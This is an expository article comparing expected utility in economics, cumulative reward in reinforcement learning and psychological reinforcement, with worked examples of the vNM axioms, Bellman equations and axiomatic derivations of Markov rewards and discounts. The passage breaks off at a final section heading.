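# Expected utility in economics and cumulative reward in reinforcement learning: where they agree and where they part

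## What economics, reinforcement learning and psychology say an agent maximizes

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics of rational choice under risk, that is, between options with uncertain results. A rational agent, such as a person or a firm, picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that studies how agents, usually programs, can learn by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and the aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards. The word "reinforcement" comes from behavioural psychology, whose learning theories explain an animal's current behaviour by the rewards and punishments that followed its earlier actions.

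The three fields use similar formulas but assign numbers to different things. Economics assigns a utility to an outcome, which may be a prize, a whole history or a state of the world. Reinforcement learning assigns a reward to each step of interaction. The psychologists' models assign a strength to the association between a cue and whatever tends to follow it.

### Utility in economics

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people judge money by its utility rather than its amount. The richer a person is, the less an extra coin matters to them, so a person can sensibly refuse a fair bet. Bernoulli assumed that people average utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that this averaging follows from four conditions on preferences, now known as the vNM axioms.

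The axioms concern lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A certain outcome counts as a lottery that yields it with probability one. The lottery $pL + (1-p)M$ yields $L$ with probability $p$ and $M$ otherwise. The notation $L \succsim M$ means that $L$ is at least as good as $M$, and $L \sim M$ means that the agent is indifferent between them. The examples use an agent who likes chocolate best, then an apple, then a banana, and adapt the fruit and sweets in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022).

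- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$, or both. Asked about an apple and a banana, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent. Having no view at all is not allowed, and that is a real restriction if some goods, such as justice and mercy, cannot be compared.
- Transitivity: if $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$. An agent who prefers chocolate to an apple and an apple to a banana must prefer chocolate to a banana.
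- Continuity: if $L \succsim M \succsim N$, there is some probability $p$ for which $pL + (1-p)N \sim M$. Some weighted coin, with chocolate on heads and a banana on tails, is exactly as good as an apple for certain.
- Independence: for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $L \succsim M$ if and only if $pL + (1-p)N \succsim pM + (1-p)N$. An agent who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", whatever the weight of the coin.

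Independence is the contentious axiom, and most rival theories of choice under risk drop or weaken it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defends it with the example of a coin that has landed but is still covered. The agent must choose between an apple and a banana. If the coin shows heads, it gets the fruit it chose, and if tails, it gets chocolate whatever it chose. The choice matters only if the coin shows heads, so the agent may as well choose as if it does. This argument works if the agent cares only about the prize it ends up with. If it would also be disappointed at narrowly missing the chocolate, a defender of the axiom would have to count that disappointment as part of the outcome.

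The vNM theorem is that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ with two properties:

$$L \succsim M \iff u(L) \ge u(M), \qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i x_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i).$$

The first property means that $u$ ranks lotteries in order of preference. The second makes the utility of a lottery equal to the expected utility of its outcomes. Any other function with both properties has the form $a\,u + b$ with $a > 0$.

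The proof builds the function from the agent's own choices. It assigns 1 to chocolate and 0 to the banana. By continuity, the agent values some biased coin flip between those two exactly as much as an apple. If that flip has a 0.6 chance of chocolate, the apple gets 0.6. Every lottery gets the average of its prizes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The starting numbers are arbitrary, much like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. With 100 for chocolate and 20 for the banana, the apple would get 68 and every comparison would stay the same. "Twice as much utility" therefore has no meaning, although the apple sits 60% of the way from the banana to the chocolate on every such scale. For the same reason, the theorem gives no way to compare one person's utility with another's.

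This construction starts with preferences and derives the numbers from them, so Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe a utility function as an "encoding" of a preference relation. The agent doesn't receive 0.6 of anything when it eats the apple, and it need not know that $u$ exists. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, similarly describes neoclassical economists as holding that people choose as if they maximized an internal value function, which is itself a theoretical construct. The founders, von Neumann and Morgenstern, call their own standpoint on utility "mainly opportunistic" in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and for simplicity they assume that everyone in the economy is after money.

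### Reward in reinforcement learning

A reward, by contrast, is something the agent receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) divides time into steps. At step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. One step later it receives a reward $r_{t+1}$ and enters a new state $s_{t+1}$. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of this loop in which the probabilities of the next state and reward, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a condition on the state, which must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

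The designer of the task picks the rewards. A robot in a maze might get −1 for every step before it escapes, and a chess program +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The chess program should not be rewarded for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture them and lose the game. Sutton and Barto also place the reward outside the agent, even when hardware inside the robot's body computes it, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will.

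What the agent maximizes is the expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, $v_\pi(s) = E_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. Because $G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, values obey a rule that links each state to the states that can follow it, the Bellman equation:

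$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,v_\pi(s')\,\big].$$

The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For the best policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of a bus engine with either low or high mileage, which a manager keeps or replaces each period. Keeping a low-mileage engine yields 1, and half the time the engine becomes a high-mileage one. Keeping a high-mileage engine yields 0.2. Replacement costs 0.5 and guarantees a low-mileage engine next period. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy is to keep the engine at low mileage and replace it at high mileage, and the two states are worth about 5.34 and 4.31. These values satisfy the Bellman equation: $1 + 0.9\,(\tfrac12 \times 5.34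 + \tfrac12 \times 4.31)$ is 5.34, and $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 5.34$ is 4.31. The economist John Rust studied a fuller version of this problem in 1987, and both fields solve it with the same equation.

Replacing the engine has a negative reward but is still the right thing to do. Haas gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which isn't enjoyable in itself but has a high expected value because it leads to a cup of coffee.

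Adding a constant to every reward can also change which policy is best, whereas adding a constant to a utility function never changes the ranking of choices. In the maze with −1 per step and no discounting, adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the best policy is to stay in the maze forever. This happens because the agent can influence the number of steps, and therefore how many times the constant is added. In a task that never ends, with $\gamma$ below 1, adding $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

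### Reinforcement in psychology

Edward Thorndike put cats in latched boxes with food outside and timed their escapes. Rawat recounts that in the 1898 experiments, the first cat in the simplest box clawed and pushed for 160 seconds before it hit the latch by accident. By the 24th trial, the same cat pressed the latch within 6 seconds. It had improved gradually, with no sign of sudden insight. Thorndike drew the law of effect from this: satisfaction "stamps in" the responses that precede it, and discomfort stamps them out. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the term "reward" in computer science back to this law and to the later study of operant conditioning, in which animals learn from the consequences of what they do.

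The law doesn't specify what the animal learns. Leon Kamin showed in 1969 that animals need more than two events happening together to learn a link between them. He first taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then sounded the noise and lit a light together before the same shock. When the light later came on alone, the rats showed no fear of it. They already expected the shock from the noise, so it didn't surprise them and they didn't learn to link it to the light.

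Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a formula in 1972. Let $V_i$ be the associative strength of cue $i$. After each trial it changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_k V_k\Big),$$

where $\alpha_i$ measures how noticeable the cue is, $\beta$ is a learning rate, $\lambda$ is 1 if the outcome arrives and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over all the cues present. The bracket is the prediction error. For a single cue with $\alpha\beta = 0.5$, the strength climbs from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, with less learning each time as the surprise wears off. In Kamin's experiment the noise already stands at 1, so the error is zero and the light learns nothing. The rule also has a less obvious consequence. Train two cues separately up to 1, then present them together with the usual outcome. The total prediction is 2, the error is −1, and both cues lose strength even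 though the outcome came every time. Animals do show this effect.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a trial as a single moment. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, extends it to predictions that unfold over many steps. The error is now

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and the learner adds a small multiple of $\delta_t$ to $V(s_t)$. With $\gamma = 0$ this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule for one cue. Haas explains the general case with Sutton's weather forecast. On Monday the forecast for Saturday is a 90% chance of rain, and on Tuesday it is 60%. One way to learn is to wait for Saturday and correct Monday's forecast then. A temporal-difference learner lowers Monday's forecast on Tuesday, because a later forecast is already evidence about the earlier one.

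The formula for $\delta_t$ replaces the averages in the Bellman equation with one observed step. If $V$ satisfies the Bellman equation for the policy in use, the errors average to zero in every state. So under suitable conditions, the estimates from a rule that grew out of experiments on animals converge to the quantity that economists compute by dynamic programming.

Psychology describes learning processes that don't by themselves amount to maximizing, whereas economics and reinforcement learning specify an objective to maximize. The Rescorla-Wagner model includes predictions but no actions. The law of effect includes actions, but an animal that repeats whatever worked last time may never try a better alternative. Temporal-difference learning becomes a way to maximize reward once an agent uses the learned values to choose its actions and explores enough to find out how good the other actions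 are.

### One choice, computed twice

Suppose an agent chooses once between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 now. Option B gives no reward now, but at the next step it gives a reward of 3 with probability one half and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9.

For the Bellman equation, work backwards. Option B leads with equal chances to a lucky state, where the next reward is 3, or to an unlucky one, where it is 0. Nothing happens afterwards, so these states are worth 3 and 0. That gives

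$$\text{A: } 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1, \qquad \text{B: } 0 + 0.9\,\big(\tfrac12 \times 3 + \tfrac12 \times 0\big) = 1.35.$$

To calculate expected utility, we instead list the complete histories. There are three: take A and get 1, take B and get 3, and take B and get 0. If the utility of a history is its return, the utilities are 1, $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, and 0. Choosing A always yields the first history, so its expected utility is 1. Choosing B yields each of the other two with probability $\tfrac12$, so its expected utility is $\tfrac12 \times 2.7 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 1.35$. These answers agree with those from the Bellman equation because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, which lets the Bellman equation take the averages one step at a time.

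A policy that picks A with probability $q$ is a lottery over all three histories, with probabilities $q$, $(1-q)/2$ and $(1-q)/2$. The same holds in problems of any length. Bowling and colleagues write the probability of a history of observations $o$ and actions $a$ as a product,

$$\Pr(o_1, a_1, \dots, o_n, a_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} e(o_i \mid \text{history so far})\;\pi(a_i \mid \text{history so far},\, o_i),$$

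where $e$ stands for the environment and $\pi$ for the policy. The environment is given, so to choose a policy is to choose a lottery over histories, and the vNM theorem applies with histories as the outcomes.

The number 2.7 comes from setting utility equal to discounted reward, not from the theorem. If the payments are money, a cautious agent might assign a utility of 1.8 to the history that ends in 3. Option B is then worth 0.9, and the agent takes A without breaking any axiom. A designer could reproduce this agent's preferences by changing the last reward from 3 to 2, since $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. With only three histories, some set of rewards will always fit. It is much less clear that one exists for long histories with many shared steps. Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals can be thought of as maximizing an expected cumulative sum of a scalar reward, amounts to assuming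 that one does.

### Translating the words

The table gives the nearest equivalents, following Rawat for the economics and for the reading of Rescorla and Wagner.

| Reinforcement learning | Economics | Psychology of learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | Utility of one period | Outcome of a trial, $\lambda$ |
| Return | Present discounted value of a stream of utilities | No direct counterpart |
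| Value | Expected utility of what follows | Associative strength, $V$ |
| Policy | Decision rule | Tendency to respond |
| Discount factor, $\gamma$ | Discount factor, $\beta$ | Zero in Rescorla-Wagner |
| Temporal-difference error | No standard counterpart | Prediction error |

Economists use "utility" both for the payoff of one period and for the number that ranks whole lotteries. Reward in reinforcement learning corresponds to the payoff of one period, and value, which ranks policies, corresponds to expected utility. The most common mistake is to match "reward" with "utility" without distinguishing the two meanings of "utility". Lambert also points out that in writing about AI alignment, "value" often means a moral principle, and that this sense and the reinforcement learning sense appear in the same papers.

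Even reward and one-period utility match only in form. A reward function, as Rawat puts it, is known and comes from outside, and the algorithm maximizes it, whereas a utility function describes a person's preferences and the analyst has to infer it from their choices. The two fields also treat the discount factor differently. Economists interpret it as a person's patience, and Tjalling Koopmans derived it in 1960 from axioms about preferences over time. In reinforcement learning it also keeps infinite sums finite, and practitioners often tune it. The equivalents in the table also assume that utility adds up over time. Economists usually assume this too, but not always. Recursive utility, for instance, combines today's consumption with a summary of tomorrow's uncertain utility, and the result need not be a sum of expected utilities.

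### What people choose and what they feel

In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this experienced utility and distinguish it from decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. The vNM function is a decision utility. The paper's example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The left one gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is indifferent between them. His decision utilities for the two toasters are therefore equal, even though using the left one gives him a much lower experienced utility.

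People with normal memories show a milder form of the same gap. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study of colonoscopy patients in Toronto who rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and later judged the procedure as a whole. The average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the last moments predicted the later judgement well, with a correlation of 0.67. The length of the procedure had a correlation of only 0.03 with the judgement, even though lengths varied widely, with a mean of 23 minutes and a standard deviation of 13. In a second study, of 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. Those patients remembered the procedure as less bad.

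Suppose someone rates their discomfort at 4, 8 and 7 in three successive minutes. The total is 19, and the average of the peak and the end is 7.5. Adding a fourth minute rated 3 raises the total to 22 but lowers the average of the peak and the end to 5.5, so the person remembers the longer episode more favourably even though it involved more pain. This affects later choices, because people generally choose to repeat the episode they remember most favourably.

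Kahneman and colleagues propose judging such choices by total utility, the sum of the pleasure or pain of each moment, with all moments weighted equally. In reinforcement learning terms, this is a return with $\gamma = 1$ and momentary feeling as the reward. The standard applies where someone has already judged that experience is what should count, as with the discomfort of a medical procedure. Kahneman and colleagues do not claim that feeling is all that matters in life.

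A patient who prefers the longer colonoscopy does badly by that standard but can still satisfy all four vNM axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). All four hold if the patient ranks lotteries over episodes by expected utility, with each episode's utility equal to minus its peak-end average. The objection to the patient's preference is that an extra minute of discomfort should count against an episode, whatever came before it. That is a claim about how moments combine over time, which the vNM axioms don't restrict.

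## The case that cumulative reward is expected utility plus one axiom about time

Several researchers argue that a reinforcement learning agent that maximizes expected cumulative reward is an expected utility maximizer whose preferences meet just one further condition. This condition specifies how the value of a history changes when an extra step comes before it. Because the condition is exact, people can check whether their own goals satisfy it.

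### The reward hypothesis

Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004 as a claim about "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The idea is now so common that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call it a dogma of the field in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Reward is enough* that maximizing reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that people study in natural and artificial intelligence. Researchers often give each ability its own goal instead, and treat language, for example, as a mixture of parsing, tagging parts of speech and judging sentiment. The paper's claim is about what pursuing reward produces, whereas Sutton's hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. Either could be true without the other. Rewards might express every goal even if no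 learner ever got good at maximizing them, and a simple reward might produce great intelligence even if no reward could express some goals. The theorems in this section bear only on Sutton's hypothesis.

The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just one desired policy. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, a designer can then give +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. The hypothesis becomes interesting when a goal also ranks the behaviours that fall short of the best. Bowling and colleagues therefore take a goal to be a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. The hypothesis is then that for every such relation, some reward and discount together rank policies in the same order.

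### Reward as a change in utility

Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the four vNM axioms. The vNM theorem, which Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, has also proved in a form that a computer can check, then supplies a utility $u(h)$ for every history $h$. The zero point of $u$ is arbitrary, so let the empty history $\varepsilon$, in which nothing has happened yet, have utility 0. Write $h \cdot t$ for the history $h$ followed by one more step $t$, where a step is an observation and the action that the agent takes in response. Now define the reward for that step as the change in utility it brings:

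$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

The rewards along a history add up to its utility, because everything in between cancels. For three steps,

$$\big[u(t_1) - 0\big] + \big[u(t_1 t_2) - u(t_1)\big] + \big[u(t_1 t_2 t_3) - u(t_1 t_2)\big] = u(t_1 t_2 t_3).$$

The expected sum of rewards therefore equals the expected utility, and this requires only the four axioms. So the reward hypothesis, if interpreted loosely enough, holds for every agent that satisfies them.

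The difficulty is that the reward $r(t; h)$ can depend on the history $h$ as well as on what happens now. Someone might like pancakes for breakfast but not want them two days running. For this person, one day of pancakes has utility 3 and one day of porridge has utility 2. Over two days, one of each has utility 5 in either order, but pancakes twice has utility only 4. The reward for pancakes on the second day is therefore $5 - 2 = 3$ after porridge but $4 - 3 = 1$ after pancakes.

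In this example one day's memory might be enough, but in general the reward can depend on everything that has happened. With 20 possible steps there are about ten trillion histories of length ten, and each may have a utility unrelated to the others. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory, or an outside observer, may be unable to compute such a reward. Sutton's hypothesis is about a signal that the agent receives, which is naturally read as a Markov reward. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, so with 20 possible steps it is a list of 20 numbers.

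### The temporal indifference axiom

Bowling and colleagues derive a Markov reward from utilities over histories by adding a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. The axiom compares how much better one history is than another, and an agent can express such comparisons through choices alone.

Suppose $A$ is better than $B$ by the same amount as $C$ is better than $D$. In utilities, $u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D)$. Moving terms across gives $u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C)$, and halving both sides turns each into the utility of a fair coin flip. So the agent is indifferent between two lotteries:

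$$\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 D \;\sim\; \tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 C.$$

If the first difference is $\alpha$ times the second, the same steps give a biased coin, with probabilities $\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}$ and $\tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$ instead of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ each.

Now write $t \cdot A$ for the lottery $A$ with the step $t$ placed in front of every history in it. The axiom is that each step $t$ has a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$ over histories,

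$$p\,(t \cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t \cdot B) + (1-p)\,A, \qquad \text{where } p = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}.$$

The difference in utility between $t \cdot A$ and $t \cdot B$ is $\gamma(t)$ times the difference between $A$ and $B$, where $\gamma(t)$ does not depend on $A$ or $B$. For example, suppose that $\gamma(t) = 1$ and a fair coin will send the agent either on a holiday or home to do housework, and that a dull train ride must come before one of the two. The agent has a one-half chance of taking the ride whichever outcome it precedes, and the axiom makes the agent indifferent about which one the ride delays.

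The recursion follows in a few lines. Let $A$ be a single history $h$ and let $B$ be the empty history. Since $t \cdot \varepsilon$ is just $t$, the axiom becomes

$$p\,(t \cdot h) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon \;\sim\; p\,t + (1-p)\,h.$$

By the vNM theorem, the two sides have equal expected utility:

$$p\,u(t \cdot h) + (1-p)\,u(\varepsilon) = p\,u(t) + (1-p)\,u(h).$$

Drop $u(\varepsilon)$, which is 0, and divide both sides by $p$. Since $(1-p)/p$ is $\gamma(t)$, writing $r(t)$ for $u(t)$ gives

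$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

If $u(t) = 2$, $u(h) = 10$ and $u(t \cdot h) = 11$, then $11 = 2 + 10\,\gamma(t)$ and $\gamma(t) = 0.9$. Testing the axiom requires other histories, to which the same 0.9 must apply. Putting $t$ before a history worth 20 must leave the value at 20, since $2 + 0.9 \times 20 = 20$, and putting it before a history worth −10 must raise the value to −7. If the agent instead valued the first combination at 16, the discount for that history would have to be 0.7, and no Markov reward could represent the agent's preferences.

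Applying the recursion repeatedly gives the return of a whole history:

$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\,\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3).$$

Conversely, reversing the algebra shows that any preferences that come from a reward and discount of this kind satisfy all five axioms. This equivalence is the main theorem of Bowling and colleagues. The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. Adding a constant to a utility function ordinarily leaves its preferences unchanged, but here the condition $u(\varepsilon) = 0$ fixes that constant. This is why adding 2 to every reward could change the best policy in the maze.

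Under the theorem, the discount factor comes from the preferences, just as the reward does. It is therefore no longer something to tune, since changing it generally changes the goal. A $\gamma(t)$ of 1 at every step gives an undiscounted total, a constant below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a value of 0 at some steps divides experience into separate episodes.

The preferences may belong to a designer rather than to the agent that learns. For that case, Bowling and colleagues apply the same theorem to the designer's own stream of observations, and the designer passes the agent rewards that already include the discount.

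### Reading rewards off choices

Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for finding the numbers in the theorem. It uses only the empty history, each single step $t$, and each step taken twice, $t \cdot t$. With 20 possible steps, that makes 41 histories instead of trillions.

The procedure sorts these histories from worst to best by asking which of two the agent prefers. It then finds each one's break-even probability between the best and the worst, as the vNM proof did for the apple. Suppose the empty history is as good as a 0.40 chance of the best, $t$ as good as a 0.50 chance, and $t \cdot t$ as good as a 0.59 chance. Measured from the empty history, $u(t) = 0.10$ and $u(t \cdot t) = 0.19$. The reward is then $r(t) = 0.10$. By the recursion, $u(t \cdot t) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(t)$, which gives

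$$\gamma(t) = \frac{u(t \cdot t)}{u(t)} - 1 = \frac{0.19}{0.10} - 1 = 0.9.$$

The formula fails for a step with $u(t) = 0$. Following $t$ with a different step $s$ fixes this, since $\gamma(t) = [u(t \cdot s) - u(t)]/u(s)$ whenever $u(s) \neq 0$. A more awkward problem is that some steps cannot follow themselves, so the agent may have to judge histories that cannot occur.

The procedure also assumes the five axioms, and its output doesn't show when they fail. For the pancake eater, $u(t) = 3$ and $u(t \cdot t) = 4$, so it returns a discount of one third for pancakes. The recursion then values pancakes followed by porridge at $3 + \tfrac13 \times 2 \approx 3.67$, less than the 4 for pancakes twice, although the eater prefers pancakes followed by porridge. Anyone who uses the procedure on real preferences should check its predictions against a few longer histories.

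### Memorylessness and additivity

A year before Bowling and colleagues, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached almost the same recursion from an axiom that is easier to grasp. They call it memorylessness. For any trajectory $\tau$ and any lotteries $L$ and $M$ over what could follow it,

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \iff L \succsim M.$$

The past never changes how the agent ranks its possible futures. (Koopmans's stationarity axiom of 1960 is a close relative.)

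To prove the recursion, fix a step $t$. The function $u(L)$ represents the agent's preferences over futures, and so does $u(t \cdot L)$, because by memorylessness the two rankings are the same. By the uniqueness part of the vNM theorem, the two functions differ only by a positive scale and a constant. Call the constant $r(t)$ and the scale $m(t)$, and the result is

$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau), \qquad m(t) > 0.$$

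So each step has a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows. If the current state determines the odds of what comes next, and the utilities of infinite trajectories exist, then some best policy depends only on the current state. This is because the past contributes only a fixed sum and a positive factor, neither of which affects which action is best now.

Bowling and colleagues show that temporal indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if $\gamma(t)$ can be any non-negative number. The equivalence fails, however, when $\gamma(t) = 0$. Nothing after such a step matters, so the agent is indifferent between $t \cdot A$ and $t \cdot B$ even if it prefers $A$ to $B$, which memorylessness as stated rules out. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) fixes this by letting each step either preserve the agent's ranking of all futures or make the agent indifferent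 among them. A step that makes it indifferent ends the episode.

Memorylessness is weaker than it looks, because it allows someone to prefer the better option at each step and still prefer a sequence made up of the worse ones. Suppose an evening consists of a dinner and then a film. The fine dinner has reward 2 and the plain one 1, while the good film is worth 10 and the dull one 8. The fine dinner leaves the diner half asleep, so it multiplies the value of the film by 0.1, while the plain dinner multiplies it by 1. The fine dinner with the good film is then worth $2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 3$, and the plain dinner with the dull film is worth $1 + 8 = 9$. The diner therefore prefers the plain dinner with the dull film, despite preferring the fine dinner taken alone and the good film after either dinner.

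Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rule it out with a stronger axiom, additivity. Suppose the agent compares two lotteries that both begin with $\tau_1$ on, say, heads, and may offer anything at all on tails. Additivity allows $\tau_1$ to be swapped for another beginning $\tau_2$ on both sides without changing the preference, even if the two lotteries differ on tails. Memorylessness allowed such swaps only when the tails were the same. The extra freedom forces the multiplier to 1. Start from a comparison that is true of any agent, since both sides are the same lottery:

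$$\tfrac12\,\tau + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon \;\sim\; \tfrac12\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12\,\tau.$$

Additivity lets us put $t$ in front of the first item on each side:

$$\tfrac12\,(t \cdot \tau) + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon \;\sim\; \tfrac12\,t + \tfrac12\,\tau.$$

Taking utilities gives $r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau) = r(t) + u(\tau)$, so $m(t) = 1$ whenever $u(\tau)$ isn't 0. The utility of a trajectory is then the plain sum of its rewards. Discounting can come back in as a chance that the world ends. A discount of 0.9 has the same effect on expected reward as a 10% chance of stopping after each step. (A yet stronger axiom, on which only the first and last states matter, makes the reward a change in a potential function.)

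### Discounts that can exceed 1

The first of these theorems, from Pitis's *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), starts from different outcomes. Its preferences are over prospects, which are pairs $(s, \Pi)$ of a state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis considered histories unsuitable because the chance events in them have already been resolved. If an agent takes a dangerous route and arrives safely, it's unclear whether to judge the history by the risk or by the result. Policies alone are also unsuitable, since which of two policies is better may depend on the state.

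Pitis uses seven axioms. Four are the vNM axioms in a form suited to strict preference. One makes the agent indifferent between two policies if they produce identical behaviour from a given state. Another is dynamic consistency, by which the agent ranks plans for later the same way before and after it takes its current action. The last, horizon continuity, concerns infinite time. A background assumption keeps earlier history from affecting preferences over prospects. The result, by the same uniqueness argument as before, is

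$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\;E\big[U(s', \Pi)\big],$$

where $a\Pi$ means taking action $a$ and then following $\Pi$, and $s'$ is the next state.

| Theorem | Preferences over lotteries of | Added to the vNM axioms | Limits on the multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowling and colleagues | Finite histories of observations and actions | Temporal indifference | Between 0 and 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite trajectories of states and actions | Memorylessness | Any positive number |
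| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite trajectories of states and actions | Additivity | Exactly 1 |
| Pitis | Pairs of a state and a policy | Three axioms and an assumption about the past | Positive, with discounting in the long run |

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider their route simpler because it needs only one extra axiom and a countable set of outcomes. It is also more practical, because people can compare two histories described to them, whereas Pitis concedes that there is no obvious way to elicit preferences over abstract prospects.

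The multiplier $\Gamma$ can exceed 1, which Meyer and Epstein had ruled out in earlier economic work. They considered an agent that forever repeats one step with a multiplier above 1. This endless repetition has a utility only if the step's reward is 0. But then adding more and more repetitions before a history of non-zero utility makes the utility of the whole sequence grow without limit, which contradicts the assumption that utilities are bounded. Pitis replies that the endless repetition may be impossible. For example, no chess game consists of the same opening move repeated over and over, so a chess player doesn't need a preference about such a game.

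A calculation shows how a multiplier above 1 can be harmless. An agent tries to stay on a high path. Each step there has reward 25 and multiplier 1.2, but half the time the agent slips to a lower path, from which the rest is worth 80. The utility $U$ of trying to stay satisfies

$$U = 25 + 1.2\,\big(\tfrac12 U + \tfrac12 \times 80\big),$$

so $U = 182.5$. If the agent never slipped, its rewards would add up to infinity, but that has probability zero. On average the high path's future counts for only $1.2 \times \tfrac12 = 0.6$ as much with each step, and the sum converges.

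### The cliff

The slipping walker is a variant of an example Pitis uses to argue against a single fixed discount. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. The low path is the best, the high path is second best, and the middle path is the worst. The middle column of the table gives the utilities Pitis assigns.

| Behaviour | Assigned utility | Utility with a fixed discount of 0.9 |
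| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start in the middle, wait one step, jump down | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, jump down twice without waiting | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, wait one step, jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | −20 |

The last column comes from fitting rewards to the first five rows. Waiting one step in the middle and then jumping is worth 70, and jumping at once is worth 80, so the reward for the waiting step must be $70 - 0.9 \times 80 = -2$. Staying in the middle forever then gives $-2/(1 - 0.9) = -20$. On the high path the reward for waiting must be $60 - 0.9 \times 70 = -3$, and staying there forever gives $-30$. The fitted rewards therefore rank the middle path above the high one, although the agent was supposed to prefer the high path.

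Changing the discount doesn't help. For any $\gamma$ below 1, the reward for waiting in the middle is $70 - 80\gamma$ and the reward for waiting on the high path is $60 - 70\gamma$. The middle reward is larger by $10(1-\gamma)$, which is always positive. Discounts that vary by path do fit all seven rows. One solution gives each step on the high path a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5, and each step in the middle a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875.

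The fixed discount gets one important thing right. From every path, the best behaviour is to jump down without delay, and the fitted rewards agree with the assigned utilities about that behaviour and its worth. Pitis proves that this is always possible. Given any preferences that satisfy the seven axioms and have a best policy, and any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, the reward

$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,E\big[U^*(s')\big]$$

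has the same best policy with the same value, where $U^*$ is the utility of acting optimally. A designer who is sure that the agent will find the best policy can therefore use a fixed discount. The cliff matters for agents that fall short. An agent that never learned to jump would be better off on the high path, but its rewards would favour the middle one.

### When a reasonable agent would refuse

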